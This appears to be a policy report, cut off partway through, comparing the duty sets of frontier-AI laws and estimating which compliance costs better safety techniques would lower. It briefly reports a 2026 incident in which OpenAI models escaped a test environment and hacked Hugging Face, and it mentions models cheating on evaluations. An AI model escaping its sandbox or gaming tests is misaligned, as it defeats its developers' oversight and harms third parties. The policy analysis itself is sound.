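# Which duties in frontier AI laws would become cheaper with better safety techniques

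## The four sets of rules and what they require

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what developers can currently build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train such models on very large clusters of chips. The same model may write software, explain a medical result or, if nothing stops it, help somebody attack a network. Since 2024 legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written rules for frontier developers, the companies that train these models. The rules deal with rare and very large harms, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or a model that escapes its developer's control.

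All four sets of rules cover models based on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can confidently predict what the model will be able to do.

Developers have no cheap, dependable way to show that a model cannot help someone make a weapon, so a law that requires them to show this is expensive to comply with. Better tests would lower that cost, but they would barely change the cost of filing a report or keeping a document for five years. The savings from better tests therefore depend on exactly what a law requires developers to do, and the four sets of rules differ on this more than their similar wording suggests.

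### SB 1047

The California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, but it remains the best example of legislation that requires developers to keep their models safe. The later state laws are largely scaled-down versions of it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. The bill had no revenue test, so a start-up that trained one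 covered model would have had the same duties as Google.

The duties began before training. A developer needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down and a written safety and security protocol in place before the first training run. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The California Legislature defined this as any of the following:

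- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The attorney general would have enforced these duties in court. Companies that rent out computing clusters would also have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

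### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places its frontier duties in Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer (the Act calls it a provider) can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, regardless of its revenue or home country.

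Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it. Words like "adequate" are imprecise, and independent experts supplied much of the missing detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55.

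Under the Code, a developer decides beforehand how much systemic risk it will accept, tests the model against that criterion, and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must justify the criterion to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the Commission can demand more. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

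### SB 53

In his veto message, Newsom asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A state working group then produced a report on regulatory practice, and Wiener returned with a narrower bill, according to *California's SB 53* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

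The enacted text of *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 53 drops the cost test in SB 1047. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

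Large developers bear most of the burden. A smaller company that crosses the compute threshold must report incidents, protect certain employees, be truthful in its statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a transparency report at each release. That report only has to give the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments and publish a "frontier AI framework", its written plan for managing catastrophic risk, covering ten listed topics.

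The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum lists these behaviours as alternatives to the casualty threshold, but the statute requires both, which makes the definition much narrower.

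Wiener left out several provisions, including the shutdown capability, the duties before training and the annual audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. He dropped the audits last. An earlier draft would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 does cover models that a company uses only in-house. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of internal use, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

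### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and an amendment of 27 March 2026 rewrote it before it took effect.

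The amendment removed the ban on risky releases. It also replaced the compute-spending test with California's revenue test, cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. Much of the commentary predates these changes and describes the ban as part of the law.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the earlier article and puts a new one in its place. Even some later commentary understates the changes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the core transparency requirements "largely intact", which may be fair to those requirements alone. The new framework's ten topics match SB 53's almost word for word. One difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California asks only for a description of the developer's approach.

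The compute and revenue thresholds now match California's too. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there. A large developer must file a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contact persons, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to a licence than anything else in the three state texts, although the statement contains nothing about the model's safety.

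DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, runs the system, and the attorney general brings cases for penalties. DIGIT has opened its registration portal, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT can make rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit, according to *New York RAISE Act* in The Paypers, a payments-industry news site.

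### The duties side by side

The table sorts nine duties by what a developer has to do about each. "Must do" means the developer has to carry out the activity. "Must describe what it does" means the developer has to publish an account of its practice, with no minimum standard for that practice. The SB 53 and RAISE entries show what applies to large developers, and the EU entries combine Article 55, the Code and the AI Act's other provisions.

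| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Must do | Must do | Must do: write, publish and follow it | Must do: write, publish and follow it |
| Capability testing | Must do | Must do | Must describe what it does | Must describe what it does |
| Safeguards or a bar on risky release | Must do: both | Must do: mitigate, and under the Code proceed only if risk is acceptable | Must describe what it does; no bar | Must describe what it does; bar removed in 2026 |
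| Cybersecurity | Must do, before training starts | Must do | Must describe what it does, for unreleased model weights | Must describe what it does, for unreleased model weights |
| Shutdown capability | Must do | Absent, though the Commission can order a model off the market | Absent | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Must do | Must do | Must do | Must do |
| Audit | Must do, every year from 2026 | Absent as an audit of compliance; the Code requires outside testing of models, with exceptions | Must describe what it does: how it uses third parties | Must describe what it does: how it uses third parties |
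| Disclosure | Must do: publish protocol and audit report, with redactions | Must do: mainly to the AI Office | Must do: publish framework and release reports | Must do: as SB 53, plus registration |
| Employee protection | Must do | Must do, through the EU's general whistleblower rules | Must do | Absent |

The model weights in the cybersecurity row are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

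Every entry in the SB 1047 column is "must do". In the SB 53 and RAISE columns, developers only have to describe what they do about testing, safeguards, cybersecurity and outside assessment. These are the four duties that depend on how good the available techniques are. The shutdown duty, which is also technical, is gone from both columns. California and New York still directly require mostly writing, publishing and reporting, and California also requires developers to protect employees who speak up.

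Suppose a developer's filter against questions about biological weapons stops most people, but a determined user can get round it in an afternoon. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that the weak filter showed a lack of reasonable care, or that the remaining risk was unreasonable and the model should not have been released. The AI Office can similarly ask whether a European developer's mitigation is adequate and whether the developer set a sensible level of acceptable risk. SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York require the developer to publish what it does about such risks, tell the truth about it, and do what it has published. The release is lawful under both laws if the developer's published framework committed it to a filter of roughly this quality.

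The two state laws require more than disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failure to comply with it is a violation in both states. A company that promises a strong filter and ships a weak one is therefore in breach, but it would not be if it had promised only the weak one. The developer chooses what to promise in its framework, and it can later lower its own standard if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. Legislators in both states wrote in each act's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but those findings create no duty.

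SB 1047 required reasonable care, which is a standard of conduct, so a developer could have met it and still seen its model cause a disaster. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It ordered results in the sense that a court could have judged whether the developer's tests and safeguards were good enough. Under SB 53 and RAISE, a court can judge whether the developer described its tests and safeguards, did so truthfully, and followed the description.

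SB 1047 and the EU rules require developers to test their models properly, so cheaper tests would make compliance cheaper. Under SB 53, a developer may spend just as much on testing, but it largely sets that amount itself, in its own framework, so better tests would do little to reduce the cost of what the statute requires of every developer.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute overrides the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. None of these is an act of Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)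 points out. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as legislating without comprehensive federal rules.

The bill most likely to change this is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would reverse much of this by preserving state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico,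 reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead without him now that Democrats have won both chambers. If her version passes, the federal act would override SB 53 and RAISE only where they are weaker.

The Paypers reports that Illinois has enacted SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two state laws but adds the independent compliance audits that California dropped. States are also discussing shutdown requirements again. Newsom has signed two further bills on safeguards and an executive order that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Hochul has said that New York could require such a switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She would probably need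 new legislation, since the final RAISE text contains no shutdown duty that DIGIT could base a rule on.

The pressure comes largely from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener considers that a mistake. California still sued OpenAI on 16 November. The claims reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) are based on public nuisance and the state's general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. SB 53 allows such a suit because its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing remedies. A developer can therefore be sued over the quality of its safeguards even if its framework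 is flawless.

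## How better techniques can lower the cost of a legal duty

Some researchers argue that work on safety techniques also makes regulation easier to pass. The argument has three premises:

- Some legal duties cost developers a lot because the methods for meeting them are immature.
- Better methods would cut that cost.
- Opposition to a duty weakens as its cost falls.

If all three are true, someone who builds a cheaper test for dangerous capabilities is also doing useful political work.

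Jacob Steinhardt's *Building technology to drive AI governance* comes close to this argument. Steinhardt, whose employer Transluce builds tools for evaluating AI systems, thinks that better measurement and lower costs have repeatedly driven regulation in other fields. In one of his examples, subsidised milk depots showed that there was a market for pasteurised milk, commercial investment then brought the cost down, and mandatory pasteurisation has since greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) gives a similar example from climate policy. Complying with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan turned out to be much cheaper than first estimated, largely because the price of renewable energy kept falling.

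AI evaluation is still expensive. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, often spends person-months on a single suite of tests, according to Steinhardt. People have to do the tasks themselves for comparison, run many trials, and work out by hand why the model succeeded or failed.

The milk and energy examples are good evidence that technology can make a duty cheaper, but weaker evidence that lower costs win over opponents. AI is also a harder case than milk, because pasteurisation deals with much the same hazard every year, while each new model may need harder tests than the last.

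### The alignment tax

The argument builds on the older idea of an "alignment tax", the extra money, extra time or lost performance that comes with building an AI system that does what people intend rather than one that may not. Two contributors to the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara, describe the extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs just as well, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between the two.

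According to the reference entry *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to this tax in his talk *Current work in AI alignment*. One is to persuade developers to accept it, or to help them coordinate so that they all do. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

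A law makes every covered developer bear the extra cost of safety, so a careful company doesn't lose out to a careless competitor. Safety research can reduce that cost. The argument that technical work helps regulation assumes that legislators will find it easier to impose a smaller cost on everyone.

Some people doubt that reducing the tax achieves much by itself. The essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research is optional without regulation, so cautious labs adopt new methods and slow down while reckless labs ignore them and pull ahead. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) A cheaper method would shrink this gap, but a reckless lab would still save something by skipping it. On this view, better techniques are a reason to want a law, whether or not they make one easier to pass.

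Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers a more recent version of Christiano's distinction. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. In its model, better techniques let a developer get more safety for each unit of usefulness it gives up, while a bigger "safety budget" means the developer is willing to give up more usefulness. The model works well when a developer chooses the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost, but badly when the pressure comes from regulators, because the developer then tries to satisfy them, and their idea of safety may differ from its own. Legislators also have to choose their measures in advance and favour ones that outsiders can check.

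Redwood Research concludes that a measure's cost to the developer is an important predictor of whether it is politically feasible, but may not explain most of its feasibility. Feasibility also depends on how easy the measure is to understand and verify, and on which groups happen to like it. A technique could therefore halve the cost of a duty and do very little to improve the bill's chances of passing.

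### The five parts of a duty's cost

O'Keefe and Frazier separate administrative costs, such as paperwork, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet a standard. They also count opportunity costs, which are what a company gives up by not using the same people and money elsewhere. For frontier AI rules it is more useful to divide the cost of a duty into five parts:

- Technical work: the staff, computing time and outside experts that a developer pays for to test a model, build safeguards or secure the model weights.
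- Delay: the revenue and competitive lead that a developer loses while a finished model waits for release.
- Paperwork: the cost of writing, filing, updating and storing documents.
- Disclosure: the damage to a developer when competitors, attackers or opposing lawyers learn something from what it reveals.
- Legal exposure: the expected cost of the penalties, damages, court orders and litigation that the duty creates.

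The cost of a legal duty should include only the costs that the duty adds. If a developer would have spent $15 million on testing without a new law and spends $20 million under it, its compliance cost is $5 million.

A duty's technique-dependent cost is the part of the total that would fall if safety methods were better. The rest is its fixed cost. The cost of technical work is mostly technique-dependent, and so is the cost of delay if the developer is waiting for test results. But a law can also impose a delay directly, and better tests would not shorten it. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a six-month "adaptation buffer" during which a developer may not distribute the weights of its most advanced models.

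Better techniques reduce a developer's risk of being held liable for harm its model causes or for poor safeguards, but no safeguard can prevent liability for filing a report late or publishing something false. Better tests could increase legal exposure in some cases. If a developer learns from its own test that a model is dangerous and releases it anyway, anyone who sues can use the result as evidence.

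Better techniques can do little to lower the cost of disclosure when a law requires publication, but they may lower it when only an auditor needs access. Steinhardt suggests that auditors could run their analyses inside secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, without being able to copy the model's weights. Cryptographic methods might also let a company prove facts about its training process without revealing how that process works. Either would make an inspection less risky for the developer.

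AI may make compliance paperwork much cheaper. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), the law professor Paul Ohm predicts that AI will push the cost of regulatory compliance so close to zero that people can no longer raise it as an objection to most new rules. However, he defines compliance as the work of interpreting rules, assessing risks, and writing reports and disclosures, and explicitly excludes the changes in behaviour and system design that a rule requires. If a law forced a developer to build a better filter and hold back a model until the filter worked, most of the cost would fall outside his definition.

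Ohm may well be right about paperwork, but the savings would come from office automation rather than better safety techniques. Paperwork is therefore a fixed cost for the purposes of this report.

### What would a duty cost if the technique were perfect and free?

The simplest way to separate the two kinds of cost is to suppose that the technique were perfect and free. The fixed cost is whatever the duty would still cost.

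A perfect and free test would make it much cheaper to comply with a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, because the developer would have a correct answer immediately. It would still have to record the result, send it to the regulator and answer any questions, but this would cost very little compared with months of testing. Perfect tests would not make it much cheaper to comply with a duty to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They would improve the plan, but someone would still have to draft it, lawyers would still have to review it, and the company would still have to deal with the reactions of competitors and critics.

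Whether a perfect technique lowers the cost of a legal duty depends on which technique it is. Suppose a developer has perfect tests but poor safeguards. The tests show that its new model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and the developer can't reliably stop the model from doing so. If the law bars unreasonably risky releases, the developer now has to hold the model back, perhaps for a long time. Its testing costs have disappeared, but its delay costs have gone up, because with imperfect tests it might have missed the problem and released the model.

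Whether a better technique lowers the cost of a duty also depends on how the law describes the duty. A developer can switch to a cheaper method as soon as one exists if the law only specifies a result, but may have to keep using the old method if the law prescribes it. Some activities also require people by definition. Ohm mentions board scrutiny, review by an oversight committee and consultation with the public. A statute that required human red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, would make developers keep paying for those people after software had become better at the job.

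This test gives an upper limit on what better techniques could save. Real techniques have errors and cost money, so the actual savings will be smaller.

### A worked example

The following figures are hypothetical. A law requires a developer to test its model before release. The developer publishes nothing about the results, so it has no disclosure cost. The table shows the developer's costs today, with a technique that halves the costs of testing, delay and expected liability, and with the same technique after regulators start to expect twice as much testing.

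| Cost ($ million) | Today | Better technique | Better technique, twice the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Delay | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Paperwork | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected liability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 75 | 39 | 74 |

In this example, the better technique saves $36 million, or 48% of the total, and $25 million of that comes from the shorter delay. If the new tests were half the price of the old ones but took just as long, and liability didn't change, the developer would save only $10 million. Even a perfect, free technique would leave the $3 million of paperwork, assuming that all of the liability came from inadequate testing.

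The last column shows how easily the saving can disappear. If a technique multiplies the cost of each unit of testing by *f*, and regulators multiply the amount they expect by *k*, the cost of testing and delay is multiplied by *f* × *k*. Here that is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so these costs return to their original level. If regulators had expected only 50% more testing (*k* = 1.5), the total would have been $56.5 million, and the developer would have kept about half of its saving.

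The developer that pays $74 million has done twice as much testing as it once did for $75 million, so the public probably gets more safety for the money. But a company that opposed the law because it cost $75 million has little reason to support it at $74 million.

Better techniques save much less on disclosure duties. Suppose a duty to publish a safety plan costs $6 million, of which $1 million is technical work and the rest is paperwork, disclosure and the risk of a lawsuit over a false statement. Halving the cost of the technical work would save $500,000, or about 8%, and even making it free would save only about 17%.

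### When the standard rises with the technique

A moving standard is a legal standard, such as "reasonable care" or "state of the art", that requires more as techniques improve, even if the legislature never amends the law. A test that was too experimental to expect of anyone in one year may be routine a few years later, and a developer that skips it then looks careless. O'Keefe and Frazier claim only that automation lowers compliance costs "holding regulation levels constant", and under a moving standard those levels rise.

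A German copyright case shows how better techniques can make a legal duty cheaper to meet. LAION, a nonprofit, built a dataset of more than 5 billion pairs of images and captions for training AI models. In doing so, it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock-photo website whose terms prohibited automated downloading. German law allows automated analysis of online material for general purposes unless the owner has opted out in a "machine-readable" way. The question was whether a sentence written for humans counted as machine-readable.

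The trial court suggested in 2024 that an opt-out written in ordinary text could count as machine-readable, because large language models can read it. Ohm uses this ruling as evidence that courts will take account of what AI can automate. But the appeal court disagreed in December 2025 and ruled for LAION, as Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes. It held that a machine must be able to interpret the opt-out and act on it automatically, and it judged this by the technology available in the second half of 2021, before such language models were widespread.

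The same sentence might well count as an opt-out for a download made today. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion on identical facts from 2025, and in *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the law firm Bird & Bird reads the judgment as implying a "dynamic, evolving standard". If they are right, better language models have increased what companies that collect data must do, even though the text of the law hasn't changed. The case concerns copyright, and Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists it as pending at the German Federal Court of Justice, so it only illustrates how a court might treat AI safety rules.

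SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have been a moving standard, and the EU's requirement to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods already is one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly avoid this problem because developers set their own standards under both laws. Legislators can also raise the standard themselves. Ohm warns that cheap compliance could tempt them to write more complex rules, since companies could use AI to handle the complexity.

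O'Keefe and Frazier propose writing "automatability triggers" into laws, so that a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a bill that restricts the export of models that would make it much easier for an amateur to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to be available to every covered company for at most $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. O'Keefe and Frazier present these numbers as placeholders.

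Under a trigger like this, the duty takes effect only after the technique exists, so no company faces it while testing is still expensive. Better techniques also bring the law into force directly, which is a much stronger connection than the hope that opponents will relent. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the obvious danger that models could learn to help with pathogens before anyone builds the test. Their trigger also covers only the cost of finding out whether a model is dangerous. A company whose model fails the test still loses what it would have earned from exports.

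### How much testing costs real developers

Public estimates of these costs are rough. In the best-known attempt, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a developer to do similar work itself, because large companies pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. If it cost $25 billion, testing would add 0.1%.

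Alexander then asked some people who work in AI labs whether this seemed right. They said most of the cost would be in "complexity, personnel, and delay", and suggested a total ten times higher, about 1% of training costs. He guessed that the next round of proposals, including outside safety audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add another 1%.

A cost of 1% on a $25 billion training run is $250 million. Testing itself accounts for $25 million of that, and complexity, personnel and delay account for the other $225 million. A technique that only halved the price of testing would save $12.5 million, or 5% of the total. Researchers who want to make these duties cheaper should therefore concentrate on tests that finish quickly and need few people to run.

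Alexander's estimate also casts doubt on the premise that lowering the cost of compliance reduces opposition. If compliance adds 1% to the cost of training, it is already cheap for a company that can afford a $25 billion training run, and cutting it to half a percent would probably change few minds. Either the opponents are mistaken about the cost or they mainly object to something else. His figure may overstate what the state laws add, because he treats SB 53 and the RAISE Act as requiring evaluations, while the final texts only require developers to describe how they test.

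Rohit Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, thinks the real cost is much higher. Alexander's calculation works only if a company can keep safety work separate from everything else it does, and Krishnan says no organisation can. Every extra review adds "coordination friction" that slows down the whole company, because engineers have to wait for other teams, attend more meetings and change their plans. He compares this with Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but which he believes strains the business by far more than 2.5%. He also expects compliance to put off some of the young researchers labs want to hire, and thinks legal uncertainty grows over time as regulators add to existing rules.

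Krishnan has a point about friction, but he doesn't measure it. Facebook's lawyers deal with every kind of law in many countries, and Krishnan accepts that the company presumably considers its lawyers worth the slowdown. Alexander's tenfold increase was also meant to cover complexity and delay, so his 1% figure already includes some of the friction. But Alexander's evidence is weak too. He relies on guesses about two nonprofits' budgets and a few conversations with lab employees. Neither knows how many days a legally required test would add to a release.

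If Krishnan is right, compliance costs are large enough to explain some of the opposition, but better techniques would reduce only part of those costs. A faster test means less waiting, but lawyers, engineers and executives still have to meet to decide whether the results are good enough, and a vague statute is no clearer. In a shorter version of their argument in Lawfare, O'Keefe and Frazier add that automation may not remove the opportunity cost of moving people and money away from their most productive use.

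Better techniques might reduce this friction if regulators agreed in advance to accept them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a company could be presumed to have followed the law if it properly used an approved compliance tool, though a regulator could still rebut that presumption. They also consider a stronger version in which using the tool would prove that the company took reasonable care. The developer's lawyers would then have much less to argue about before a release. But regulators would need to be confident that the tool made models safer and that companies couldn't pass by feeding it incomplete or misleading information.

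## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the EU rules already do. Software can now write, run and grade some of these tests for a few dollars each. But developers have to test every new model, and newer models need longer and harder tests. The duty becomes cheaper only if the price of testing falls faster than the amount of testing grows.

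### What counts as adequate testing

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training a model, including a procedure for testing with reasonable care whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill prescribed no particular tests or pass mark for the assessment before release. A court would have considered how rigorous the developer's evaluation was and how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A better test at one company could therefore have led courts to expect more of the others.

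The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. It also had to re-evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards every year.

The procedure also had to cover "post-training modifications", which include fine-tuning the model, giving it new tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. In practice, a developer would have had to test several versions of its model and work out what other people might add to it. This is hardest when anyone can download the model weights.

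In Europe, Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A less advanced method is enough only if it conclusively rules out the risk. For a full assessment, the Code expects the following:

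- The results are accurate, reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test.
- The testers draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could.
- The testers have adequate time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days.
- They have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who check whether a software fault has lowered the score.
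- Qualified outside evaluators test the model too.

A developer may go without outside evaluators if it has searched and found nobody suitable, or if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already shown to be safe. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must repeat the full assessment before releasing a change that materially undermines its earlier conclusions, and it must normally update its report on its most capable models every six months. Between full assessments, it can use lighter, automated tests that don't have to meet all these standards.

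SB 53 and the RAISE Act let large developers decide how much to test, but require them to describe their tests, carry them out as described and summarise their risk assessments at each release.

### Where the money and time go

Testers design tasks, draw out the model's full ability, run the model on the tasks and grade the results. To interpret the scores, they may also need to know how well people do on the same tasks. For some risks they have to watch people work with the model's help.

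Writing test tasks has become very cheap in some fields. *SecProbe* (2026) describes a system in which five AI agents write cybersecurity tasks for testing coding agents. Each task costs about $0.64 in model use, so a set of 353 would cost about $226. Running nine models on that set, with two agent programs, would cost about $5,000, more than 20 times as much as writing it. But software can both write and check these tasks. A realistic task that takes an expert two weeks, or one done in a laboratory, needs far more human work.

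Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer or fine-tune it. This takes skilled engineers, and spending more on computing doesn't guarantee a better result. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, reports in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) that on one web browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 to run completed 40% of the tasks, while an agent built on a different model cost $171 and completed 42%.

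The table gives the EvalEval Coalition's figures for the cost of running some well-known tests of AI agents. None directly measures whether a model is dangerous, but skill at software and research is relevant to cyberattacks and to models that escape human control.

| Test | What the model has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that require tools and web searches | $8 to $2,829 |
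| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine tests, each with nine models | About $40,000 |
| The same, with eight runs of everything | As above | About $320,000 |

The repeated runs matter because agents are unreliable. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded 60% of the time in a single run, but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed in all eight runs. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability also needs many attempts, because it has to find out whether the model can ever do the task.

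AI models have made grading cheaper too. A small model can apply PaperBench's 8,316 grading criteria for about $66 per paper, compared with about $830 for a larger model. Automated grading works best when a program can check the answer, such as by running the code. People still have to read suspicious successes to find out whether the model solved the problem or cheated.

Automation helps much less with human baselines, which measure how people perform on the same tasks. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, drew on 71 attempts by experts, who each had up to eight hours. Testers can reuse a baseline for later models, but only until the tasks become too easy for them. METR (2026) points out that most tests of whether agents can improve AI training methods have no human baseline, or one that stops at 8 or 40 hours. Longer baselines would require paying experts for weeks of work on problems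 whose only purpose is to test a model.

### A trial with people

The most expensive kind of evaluation is a trial in which people attempt a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, with and without a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial on laboratory biology published at the time.

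The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a biosafety laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

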